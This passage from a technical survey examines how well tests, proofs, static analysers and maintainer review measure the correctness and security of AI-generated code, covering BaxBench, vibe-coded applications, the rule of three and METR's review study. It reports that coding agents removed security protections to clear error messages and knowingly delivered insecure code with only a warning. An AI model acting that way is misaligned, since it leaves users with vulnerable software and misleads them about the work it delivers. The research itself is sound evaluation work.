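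The experts' tests for excessive memory use usually check whether a small request causes a large jump in memory use, which is good evidence of a flaw. AutoBaxBuilder's tests often send many requests at once and report a vulnerability if memory use passes a fixed limit. This is weaker evidence, because a server needs more memory to handle more requests, and protection against too many requests usually belongs in other software in front of the application. Some frameworks give the programmer no way to prevent the problem. Von Arx and colleagues left these tests out of their main results.

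In a second review, three of the researchers and a colleague independently rated 31 attacks from 12 scenarios. They judged the attack sound in about 97% of their ratings, and all four agreed on most of the attacks. They found it much harder to say whether an attack was thorough enough to catch the same flaw in a differently written program. About 71% of those ratings were favourable, but the reviewers agreed on only seven of the 31 attacks (23%).

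That disagreement matters because there is no accepted standard for how many variants of an attack a suite should try. If four people who know the benchmark well can't agree, readers learn little from a claim that a suite "covers" command injection.

### An upper bound on security

A secure program resists every attack, including all those in the suite. If every successful attack reveals a real flaw and the functional tests reject no correct program, then

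share of programs that are correct and secure ≤ secure pass rate.

The secure pass rate equals the true share of secure programs only if the suite catches every program with a flaw. Adding attacks can lower the rate but never raise it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a secure pass rate of 60% on the 28 scenarios with the experts' tests and 44% with the generated ones. If both suites fail only programs that have a flaw, the true share is at most 44%. It is probably lower, since some programs that pass the generated tests would fail the experts' tests.

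*BaxBench* calls its rate a strict upper bound, but that is too strong if some of its tests reject good programs. The faulty animation test rejected some, and a spurious memory attack can too. Such errors push the rate down, perhaps below the true share of good programs, while missed vulnerabilities push it up.

One unsound attack could cause every program written for its scenario to be rejected, and with 12 equally weighted scenarios that could lower scores by more than eight percentage points. Von Arx and colleagues argue that unsound attacks can have lowered scores by at most 3.23 points, because their reviewers rated 96.77% of attacks as sound, but this doesn't follow.

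For LSCBench the bound may be especially loose, because each scenario targets a single vulnerability.

AutoBaxBuilder also produced 40 new scenarios, released as AutoBaxBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best among the models tested, with a functional score of 83% and a secure pass rate of 36%. On the ten hardest scenarios, the secure pass rate was 25%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on another set of 40 scenarios, which different models had helped to build (a correlation of 0.91 for the secure pass rate). The rankings therefore seem fairly robust, but two suites can rank the same model as safest while missing the same vulnerabilities.

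### Failures in applications people actually use

Benchmark makers decide in advance which failures to look for. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead searched finished vibe-coded applications for vulnerabilities of any kind. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and leaves nearly all the programming to an AI agent.

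The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code. They picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were running publicly. AI agents searched the code and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. An automated check, followed by a review of each remaining case by two of the researchers, reduced these to 1,186 vulnerabilities.

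Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. Injection flaws affected 54% of the applications. In one application, a command injection flaw gave an attacker full control of the server side. The study didn't include a comparable group of applications written by people, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from using AI.

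The researchers attribute 658 of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) to "hidden security rules", which are necessary for safety but missing from the user's request. Examples include checking permissions on the server and making outside text harmless before displaying it. Breaking such a rule usually changes nothing the user can see. LSCBench and SusVibes test for this kind of failure.

Other failures arose while a project was changing. In one application, the agent added an access check for a new group of features but left 11 older ones unprotected. In another, it postponed checking passwords at login and never added the check. Agents also removed protections to clear an error message. These three patterns account for 260 vulnerabilities, or 22%. A benchmark that gives an agent one task and tests the result once is unlikely to reproduce them, because they depend on a series of changes. Another 72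 vulnerabilities depended on something the user had to do, such as keeping a database backup out of a public code repository.

Deng and colleagues then tested what might prevent such failures. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They used eight combinations of model, prompt and agent setup, and ran each three times per vulnerability. The original flaw, or a similar one, came back in 434 of 1,680 runs (25.8%).

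The rate was 25.7% with a short, non-expert prompt. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced it to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Telling the agent to review its own changes made little difference. A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used its own judgement less. If this effect is general, the long specifications in LSCBench may make agents look less secure than they would with a short request.

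Repeating the same run three times gave different results for 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and setup, so one attempt at a task is poor evidence of how an agent will handle that flaw. In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

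## What does a clean result say about cases never tested?

If a function accepts only a few inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. This is an exception to Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. For nearly all software, most inputs remain untried, and Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* warns that a sample of tests will miss whole classes of critical cases. A clean result can still give some information about the untried inputs, but how much depends on how the tester chose the tests.

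### When passing would prove a program correct

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out when passing a set of tests would imply that a program is correct. They considered rules for choosing tests, such as "run every line at least once". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain the two properties a rule needs for this. A rule is reliable if the program passes either all the test sets that follow it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that follows the rule reveals it.

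Suppose a program contains an error but passes a test set chosen by a rule that is both valid and reliable. Since the rule is valid, some other test set that follows it would reveal the error. But reliability means that the program must pass every set that follows the rule or fail every one, so it should have failed the first set too. Since it passed, it cannot contain an error.

Ordinary rules for choosing tests lack either reliability or validity. The rule "run every line" is unreliable for the faulty base converter described earlier, because a test set that tries only 8 and one that also tries 0 both run every line, but the program passes the first and fails the second. For the one-line calculator, the rule "send only ordinary sums" is reliable because the program passes every such set, but it is not valid because none of those sets reveals that the program runs visitors' code.

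Goodenough and Gerhart proved that well-structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, but the theorem is useful only to someone who can show that a particular test is reliable. They also showed by example that even testing every path through the code is usually not enough. Zhu and colleagues note that no computable rule for choosing tests can guarantee both reliability and validity.

### Three hundred clean runs

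It is easier to support the weaker claim that a program rarely fails. Suppose the program fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. The chance that the program passes all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If runs are independent, a program that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of producing 300 clean runs. A program that fails more often has a smaller chance.

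After n clean runs, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from setting the chance of n clean runs to 5% and solving for the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had reported a series of operations without complications. The approximation works well when n is above 30.

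The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that this program's failure rate is below that limit. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine such assumptions with the results of random tests. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next run fails after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.33% after 300.

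Passing a small suite is weak evidence about untested inputs, even if the tests are treated as a random sample. When a program passes all n tests, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With three tests, the number MBPP has per problem, the program could still fail on up to 63% of inputs. The limit falls to 31% with eight tests, roughly HumanEval's average, and to 0.4% with EvalPlus's 764.

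### Why the rule seldom applies

The rule assumes that the tests are drawn independently and at random from the inputs the program will receive in use. People who write tests choose inputs for a reason, such as a bug report or a suspicion that the code mishandles empty lists. Forty well-chosen tests may catch more faults than a thousand random ones, but no formula turns a pass on all forty into a failure rate. EvalPlus generates many of its inputs by making small changes to others, so its 764 tests are not independent.

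Retrying also breaks the rule. Suppose a model keeps writing new programs for a task, and each fails on a different 1% of inputs. About one in 20 will pass a suite of 300 random tests by luck. A developer who has the model retry until the tests pass will need about 20 attempts on average, and the program that finally passes will be no better than the rest. The 1% limit holds for a program chosen before the tests are run.

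Attackers are a bigger problem because a failure rate counts each input according to how often users send it, whereas an attacker can search for one input that works and send it every time. If one ordinary request in a trillion would trigger a flaw, a million random tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Visitors to the one-line calculator almost never send it program code, so its failure rate in ordinary use is close to zero. The rule of three would give a correct limit on that rate but no useful information about security.

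### How many runs a very low failure rate takes

Some software has to fail far less than 1% of the time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission may be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

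If the system handles ten inputs a second, the requirement allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 10¹⁵ runs without a failure to support the claim that the system meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs could predict a program's final reliability. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% between the first fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

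Computers can now run far more tests. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 projects. If it had spent all that effort on one program, it could have reached 10¹⁵ runs in just over three months. But the rule of three would apply only if those inputs resembled real use and every answer was checked. Services like OSS-Fuzz mainly look for crashes and memory errors, which a computer can recognize without knowing the right answer.

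### Behaviours seen only once

Böhme compares testing to an ecological survey. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest know they have missed some species, and they estimate how many from the rare ones they caught. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the code, as its species.

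The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour:

U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has triggered. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on Enigma codes in the Second World War.

Suppose a tester sends 100 random requests to a web service and sees seven behaviours, which occur 60, 25, 10, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three behaviours occurred once, so the estimated chance that the next request shows a new behaviour is 3/100, or 3%. If the 100 requests are put in a random order, the last one shows something new only if it is one of the three that triggered a behaviour no other request did, which has a 3% chance. The formula assumes that the 101st request is about as likely to show something new as the 100th.

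A related formula gives an estimated lower limit of about f₁²/(2f₂) for the number of unseen behaviours, where f₂ is the number of behaviours that occurred exactly twice. In the example, f₂ is 1, so at least four or five behaviours are probably still unseen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests applying this kind of estimate to mutants, with each rejected mutant as a species, to estimate how many mutants tests could ever reject. This could help with the problem of equivalent mutants.

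Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and only one input had taken each of 447 paths. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs, the number of paths taken only once had dropped to 95, and the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million.

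A first crash would also count as a new behaviour, so Böhme uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. The rule of three gives a tighter bound of about five in 100 million after 63.6 million clean runs. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the tests have yet to reach. However, it gives zero if every known behaviour has occurred at least twice, even though new behaviours may remain.

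Both methods assume that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout testing. Their results apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, so a fuzzer that produces only valid image files cannot show how a program handles invalid ones. A wrong answer on a path that has already been run also goes unrecorded unless something checks the answer.

AFL breaks the assumption of constant chances by design. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and tries variations of it, which makes nearby behaviours more likely. Ten minutes into one run, the tests had executed 70.5% of the library's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The estimates of the total number of paths were also unsteady. The figures after 12 hours imply about 6,400 paths and those after 24 hours about 5,200, which is fewer than the 5,392 AFL had found by the end of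 the week.

In a larger test, Böhme ran the fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours, and found that the estimation errors were reasonably small and shrank as testing continued. But in 2021, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn as they go, and proposed corrected estimators.

### 392 tasks from 28 scenarios

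A benchmark score is also an estimate from a sample of tasks. *BaxBench* repeats each of its 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks. A model that misunderstands the Calculator scenario in one framework will probably misunderstand it in others, so 14 Calculator results contain less information than results from 14 unrelated scenarios.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. If every cluster has m tasks and the results of two tasks in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks are worth about as much as

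n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this formula to *BaxBench* with a range of assumed correlations.

| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent number of independent tasks | 95% margin for a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | ±5 points |
| 0.2 | 109 | ±9 points |
| 0.5 | 52 | ±14 points |
| 1 | 28 | ±19 points |

Even a modest correlation between tasks nearly doubles the margin of error. An eight-point gap between two models that might be clear if the tasks were independent could then be hard to distinguish from chance. Running every task ten times would reduce the noise from a model's changing answers, but it would not add scenarios. LSCBench has the same problem because its 450 tasks come from 150 vulnerabilities.

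*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends calculating uncertainty by cluster when questions come in related groups. For each cluster, the calculation adds up how far the results lie above or below the overall average, then squares the sum. These differences mostly cancel out if the results are unrelated, but they accumulate if the results tend to go wrong together, which widens the margin of error.

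With only 28 clusters, the usual margins may be unreliable. They rest on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a 20-question test in which a model spells out words using 26 tools, one for each letter. If a model answered all 20 correctly, the usual formula would give a margin of zero, while the exact limit from the previous calculations would still allow a failure rate of up to 14%.

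Clustering matters most for rare failures, because few scenarios test for them. *BaxBench* tests for code injection in three scenarios, which make up 42 tasks. If a model's programs resisted the attack in all 42, and the tasks were independent random trials, the failure rate would be below about 7% with 95% confidence. If each scenario counted as one trial, the limit would be 63%. Neither limit extends to web services in general, because experts chose the three scenarios rather than drawing them at random.

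### When a model's programs disagree

All these methods need a way to tell whether a program has failed. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for errors without knowing the right answers. The researchers ask a model to write the same program several times and run the versions on the same inputs. If two versions give different answers and only one answer can be right, at least one version is wrong.

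They define a model's error E on a task as the chance that a randomly generated program gives the wrong answer on a random input. Its incoherence I is the chance that two such programs give different answers. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most E + E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

If two versions of a program disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 15%. The disagreement rate gives no upper limit on error, since a model that always makes the same mistake produces versions that never disagree.

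Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier on HumanEval and the checked version of MBPP. For each task, they generated ten programs per model and 1,000 inputs, and used the reference solution only to evaluate the method. Disagreement among a model's programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which the model made errors and 69% of those in MBPP. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92.

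Generating more programs improved error detection more than trying more inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with 50, while the model cost rose from about $2 to $44. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased the rate only from 68% to 74%. Setting the model to give more varied answers also exposed more errors.

The method produced no false alarms because, by definition, a correct program matches the one reference solution, and two programs that disagree cannot both match it. This is not evidence that the method would produce no false alarms in practice. When a specification allows several answers, as in the Django date example, two correct programs can disagree, and the inequality no longer holds.

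Agreement is much less informative than disagreement. When a model's programs showed no disagreement, they were still wrong on an average of 19% of inputs for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. Some of these MBPP errors may come from vague descriptions that the models consistently read differently from the person who wrote the reference solution.

Valentin and colleagues also calculate that 299 comparisons without a disagreement are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. This calculation is the exact form of the rule of three. Each comparison should use two freshly generated programs, but the experiments reused the same ten programs for 1,000 inputs to save money, so the comparisons are clustered, much like *BaxBench*'s tasks. Even 299 independent comparisons would not limit how often the programs are wrong, only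 how often they disagree.

Engineers hoped to make safety-critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions and a million inputs, in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

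Programs from a single model probably share even more mistakes than programs by separate teams, because Ma and colleagues found that models' errors cluster much more tightly than people's. Different models can share a mistake too. In LSCBench's LocalAI task, all six agents left out the same restriction, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the omission.

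## Can proof, static analysis or human review cover what tests leave out?

Even large test suites rarely cover every input, so some researchers also judge generated code in other ways. A mathematical proof can cover every permitted input. Static analysis examines source code without running it, and human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. All three methods sometimes give wrong results too.

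### The case for proofs

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as programs. Each task would come with a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. The model would have to prove that its program meets the specification on every permitted input, and a small, fixed piece of software would check each step of the proof. The paper's experiments use Lean, a programming language also used to write formal mathematics.

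Amrollahi and colleagues point out that HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench all needed stronger tests after researchers found wrong programs that passed. They agree that the new tests caught real bugs, but argue that the new suites are also finite and that later models can fail in ways those suites don't check.

They also argue that random tests can easily miss rare bugs. By the formula (1 − p)ⁿ from the previous section, a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The binary search in Java's standard library contained a rare bug like this for nearly a decade. It added two positions together to find the middle of a list, and in an enormous list, which nobody had tested, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store.

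Training may make the problem worse, because a company that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards it for wrong programs that pass. Test suites also reject many correct programs, so Amrollahi and colleagues overrate them when they describe the programs that pass a suite as all the correct ones plus some wrong ones.

Dijkstra pointed out that a finite set of tests can't show that a program has no bugs. There are also properties that no algorithm can decide for all programs, such as whether a program always stops. A tester who has waited an hour can't know whether the program would have stopped a minute later. A proof can settle the question for one program, for example by showing that some whole number shrinks at every step and can never fall below zero. The proof checker doesn't have to solve the general problem, because it only checks the proof it is given.

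This argument is sound, but few people claim that tests prove a program correct. How useful proofs are in practice depends on how often models can produce them and on what the specifications contain.

### How often models can prove their code correct

Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 two sets of small Lean problems, Verina and VeriBench. Each model wrote one program per problem. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those attempts failed, it had up to 50 more to prove that the program violated the specification on some permitted input.

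| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, and the model proved it correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, and the model proved it wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, with no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

On Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 20% of its passing programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 26%. On VeriBench, each model managed one proof.

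Neither model proved any passing program wrong, so the experiment gives no evidence that the tests accepted wrong programs. Amrollahi and colleagues rightly object that a user has no machine-checked reason to trust the unproved programs, but they accept that most of these are probably correct. The experiment therefore measures how well models write proofs, not how much the tests miss. The researchers also capped each reply at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for a difficult proof, and much stronger models have come out since.

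Success rates in other studies depend on how much of the work the model has to do. DafnyBench gives a model a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and asks it to restore missing hints the checker needs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one, and at least one of the newer models solved about 96% of the tasks.

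Models do worse when they have to write a whole program and its proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests this on classical algorithms. With eight rounds of repair, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 43% of the problems in Dafny, 12% in Lean, and 12% in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. An earlier benchmark, Vericoding, reported success rates above 80% in Dafny, so results depend heavily on the choice of problems.

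In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), models had to write both the formal specification and the program from a plain-language description. Five of the seven open models produced no verified program for any of the 11 problems. The best, Gemma 4, had a 55% success rate with five attempts per problem.

Models can also produce false acceptances, which are programs that pass the proof checker with a valid proof but don't solve the problem. When *AlgoVeri* filtered out programs that passed the checker but did not follow the instructions, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell by about 15%.

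### Proofs about bugs from SWE-bench

Verina and VeriBench consist of single functions. To show that proofs can also apply to the software in SWE-bench, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six of its bugs, two each from SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy.

One of the SymPy bugs affected a function that generates derangements, which are rearrangements of a list in which no item keeps its place. The faulty code compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This made no difference for lists that were already sorted, but for the list 1, 0, the code accepted 1, 0 as a derangement, although neither item had moved. The Lean specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list at every position. The developers' fix satisfies this for all lists, and the list 1, 0 is a counterexample for the faulty version.

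The six specifications have a median length of only 28 lines. Amrollahi and colleagues chose these bugs for clarity from about 20 attempts. Some of the other attempts relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project.

The researchers stress that each project's own tests accepted the faulty code, whereas the specification rejects it. These must be the tests from before the fix, because SWE-bench includes a bug only if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty version. The researchers also wrote the specifications after the bugs were public. So these cases don't show that proofs catch bugs SWE-bench's tests miss. A better argument for the specifications is that each covers every input, while the developers' new tests try only a few.

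Each specification covers only the property that the bug violated. A function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy the specification for derangements. Another specification concerns a crash in Astropy when the library combined two datasets' masks, which mark unusable values. It requires only that the operation not end in an error, so code that returned the wrong mask would satisfy it. The proofs also apply to short Lean versions of the logic, not to the Python code that people run, so somebody has to check that the two match.

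### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. Suppose the calculator's specification requires the service to return the right value for every well-formed arithmetic expression. The one-line version meets this requirement if the language's built-in evaluator handles arithmetic correctly. A model could prove that this program meets its specification even though visitors could still run code on the server.

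Verina and VeriBench have the same gap, because each proof has to cover only the inputs permitted by the problem's precondition. An attacker's input will often fall outside it. A proof about what a function returns also doesn't cover how long the function takes, so it would not reveal the flaw in the Django password check that exposed usernames through its timing.

Amrollahi and colleagues reply that mistakes in a specification are easier to manage than gaps in a test suite. A specification is a single statement with an exact meaning, so reviewers can settle what it requires even if they disagree about whether it is the right statement. With a test suite, they have to infer the intended rule from examples. Amrollahi and colleagues propose that experts review each specification while building the benchmark, looking for statements that are trivially true or too weak. Each task would need this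 review only once, however many models were later tested.

Proofs could also help with security testing. Experts who reviewed AutoBaxBuilder's attacks could rarely agree on whether an attack was thorough enough to catch the same flaw in a differently written program. A proof that the service never runs a visitor's text as code would rule out every attack that relies on doing so. But someone would first have to think of that requirement, and the proof would be far harder to write than the six SWE-bench proofs because it would have to account for the web framework and every library that handles the text. Amrollahi and colleagues say that the necessary tools are still missing for programs with many files, stored data or several simultaneous processes.

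### Examining code without running it

Static analysers come with rules about dangerous code, so nobody has to write a specification for each program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes several common tools. Bandit breaks a Python program into its grammatical parts and runs security checks on them. Semgrep looks for code that matches patterns in a set of rules. CodeQL, which Pearce and colleagues used to judge Copilot's programs, stores the code in a database and can trace data from one function to another. An analyser like CodeQL could follow a visitor's text from the web request to the calculator's built-in evaluator and report the danger without anyone sending an attack.

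Static analysers can examine code that no test runs, such as a rarely used error handler. *BaxBench* acknowledges this advantage but argues that it matters less for its benchmark, because its attacks target concrete vulnerabilities that follow from each application's specification. This argument is not very convincing, since AutoBaxBuilder later found a command injection risk in FrameExtract that the benchmark's experts had not tested for.

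The practical reasons *BaxBench* gives for using attacks instead of static analysers are better. Analysers raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Many are available only as paid services, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat a measurement. An analyser also has to support every language and framework tested, and *BaxBench* uses 14 frameworks in six languages. A sound attack can be run against code in any of them, and its success shows that the flaw is real.

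Many of a static analyser's mistakes come from its fixed lists. To trace untrusted data, it needs a list of the places where that data enters a program and another of the operations that can do harm. It will miss a flaw if the data enters somewhere that isn't on the first list. It will also raise a false alarm if the program makes the data safe in a way that the analyser doesn't recognize.

### How often analysers are wrong about generated code

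*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgments of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One reviewer checked every program for the one weakness its task targeted, and a second independently checked 108 of them. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable.

| Tool | Share of vulnerable programs flagged | Share of warnings that were right |
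|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of Semgrep's warnings were false alarms. Semgrep still rated 60% of the programs secure, almost the same as the 61% that reviewers rated secure, because its false alarms and misses were about equally common. Semgrep would therefore look almost perfect if only the overall percentage were reported.

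The choice of static analyser can also change a benchmark's result substantially. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports security scores of 99% with CodeQL, 75% with Bandit and 65% with Bearer. When the researchers checked 44 samples by hand, they found that each tool had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Some tools also have no rules for certain weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) aimed to check for all of MITRE's Top 25 weaknesses but found that CodeQL covered only some of them.

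Researchers still rely heavily on static analysis. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysers to judge the code, and four of those eight involved no human inspection.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested how often code that raises no static analysis warnings is open to attack. Bandit and Semgrep gave no warnings for 654 of 1,355 Python programs from three security datasets. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, flagged possible vulnerabilities in 235 of those 654. An agent using the same model then wrote attacks and ran them in a sealed-off environment. It fully or partly confirmed a vulnerability in 95 programs, or 14.5% of the 654.

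Neither analyser had flagged some of the weaknesses that the agent confirmed most often, including predictable random numbers and password storage that is too easy to crack. Both weaknesses can be hard to detect from a general pattern because the risk can depend on how the code is used. For example, a predictable random number is harmless in a game but dangerous in a login token.

The 14.5% doesn't apply to ordinary generated code, since the datasets consist of security exercises and deliberately vulnerable programs. Even for these programs it could be too low, because the agent never attacked the 419 in which the model suspected nothing. It could also be too high, since it includes partial confirmations and the agent itself wrote the surrounding code that made each attack possible. The study can't show how many of the analysers' warnings were false alarms, because the researchers attacked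 only programs without warnings.

### What maintainers would merge

A human reviewer can judge whether a change does what the project needs, including things that no rule or specification mentions. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model.

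Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' passing patches. On average, the models' corrected scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

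The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The result also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR estimated the task length, in the time a person would need, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. METR considers the gap reliable, but not the exact lengths, because SWE-bench's tasks don't vary much in length.

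### Faulty patches and untidy ones

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality includes code that is too long or ignores the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests accepted a program that doesn't work, so METR's "half" is not a false acceptance rate.

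How common each of these reasons was varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, and GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

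Many of the rejected patches needed more than one small correction. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to one they could merge. When METR counted every patch that passed the tests and was rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches reached 80%.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. It covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and newer models might do better. Some conditions favoured the models, such as METR's request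 that maintainers not penalize patches for missing tests.

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. The maintainers checked this on 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. The sample was small and METR did not choose it at random, and the later audits of unfair tests suggest that wrong rejections are more common.

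The study doesn't show how well maintainers find vulnerabilities, because METR asked them for an ordinary review. People can be consistent when they know what to look for. The two reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study knew which weakness each program might contain, unlike a maintainer reading an ordinary patch, and they reached an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 means complete agreement.

### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

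Few maintainers have time to review every attempt by every new model, so Cognition's FrontierCode uses software to apply the written criteria described earlier (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Tests check what the program does, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Other checks limit which files the model may change, or require the model's own tests to fail on the original code. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the names in a submitted solution, which should prevent rejections like the one over get_annotation.

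Before any model attempts a task, its author also looks for false acceptances by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and for false rejections by trying to fail with a correct one that works differently. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but it is unclear what improved, because the figure refers in one place to false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro and in another to all wrong verdicts compared with several benchmarks.

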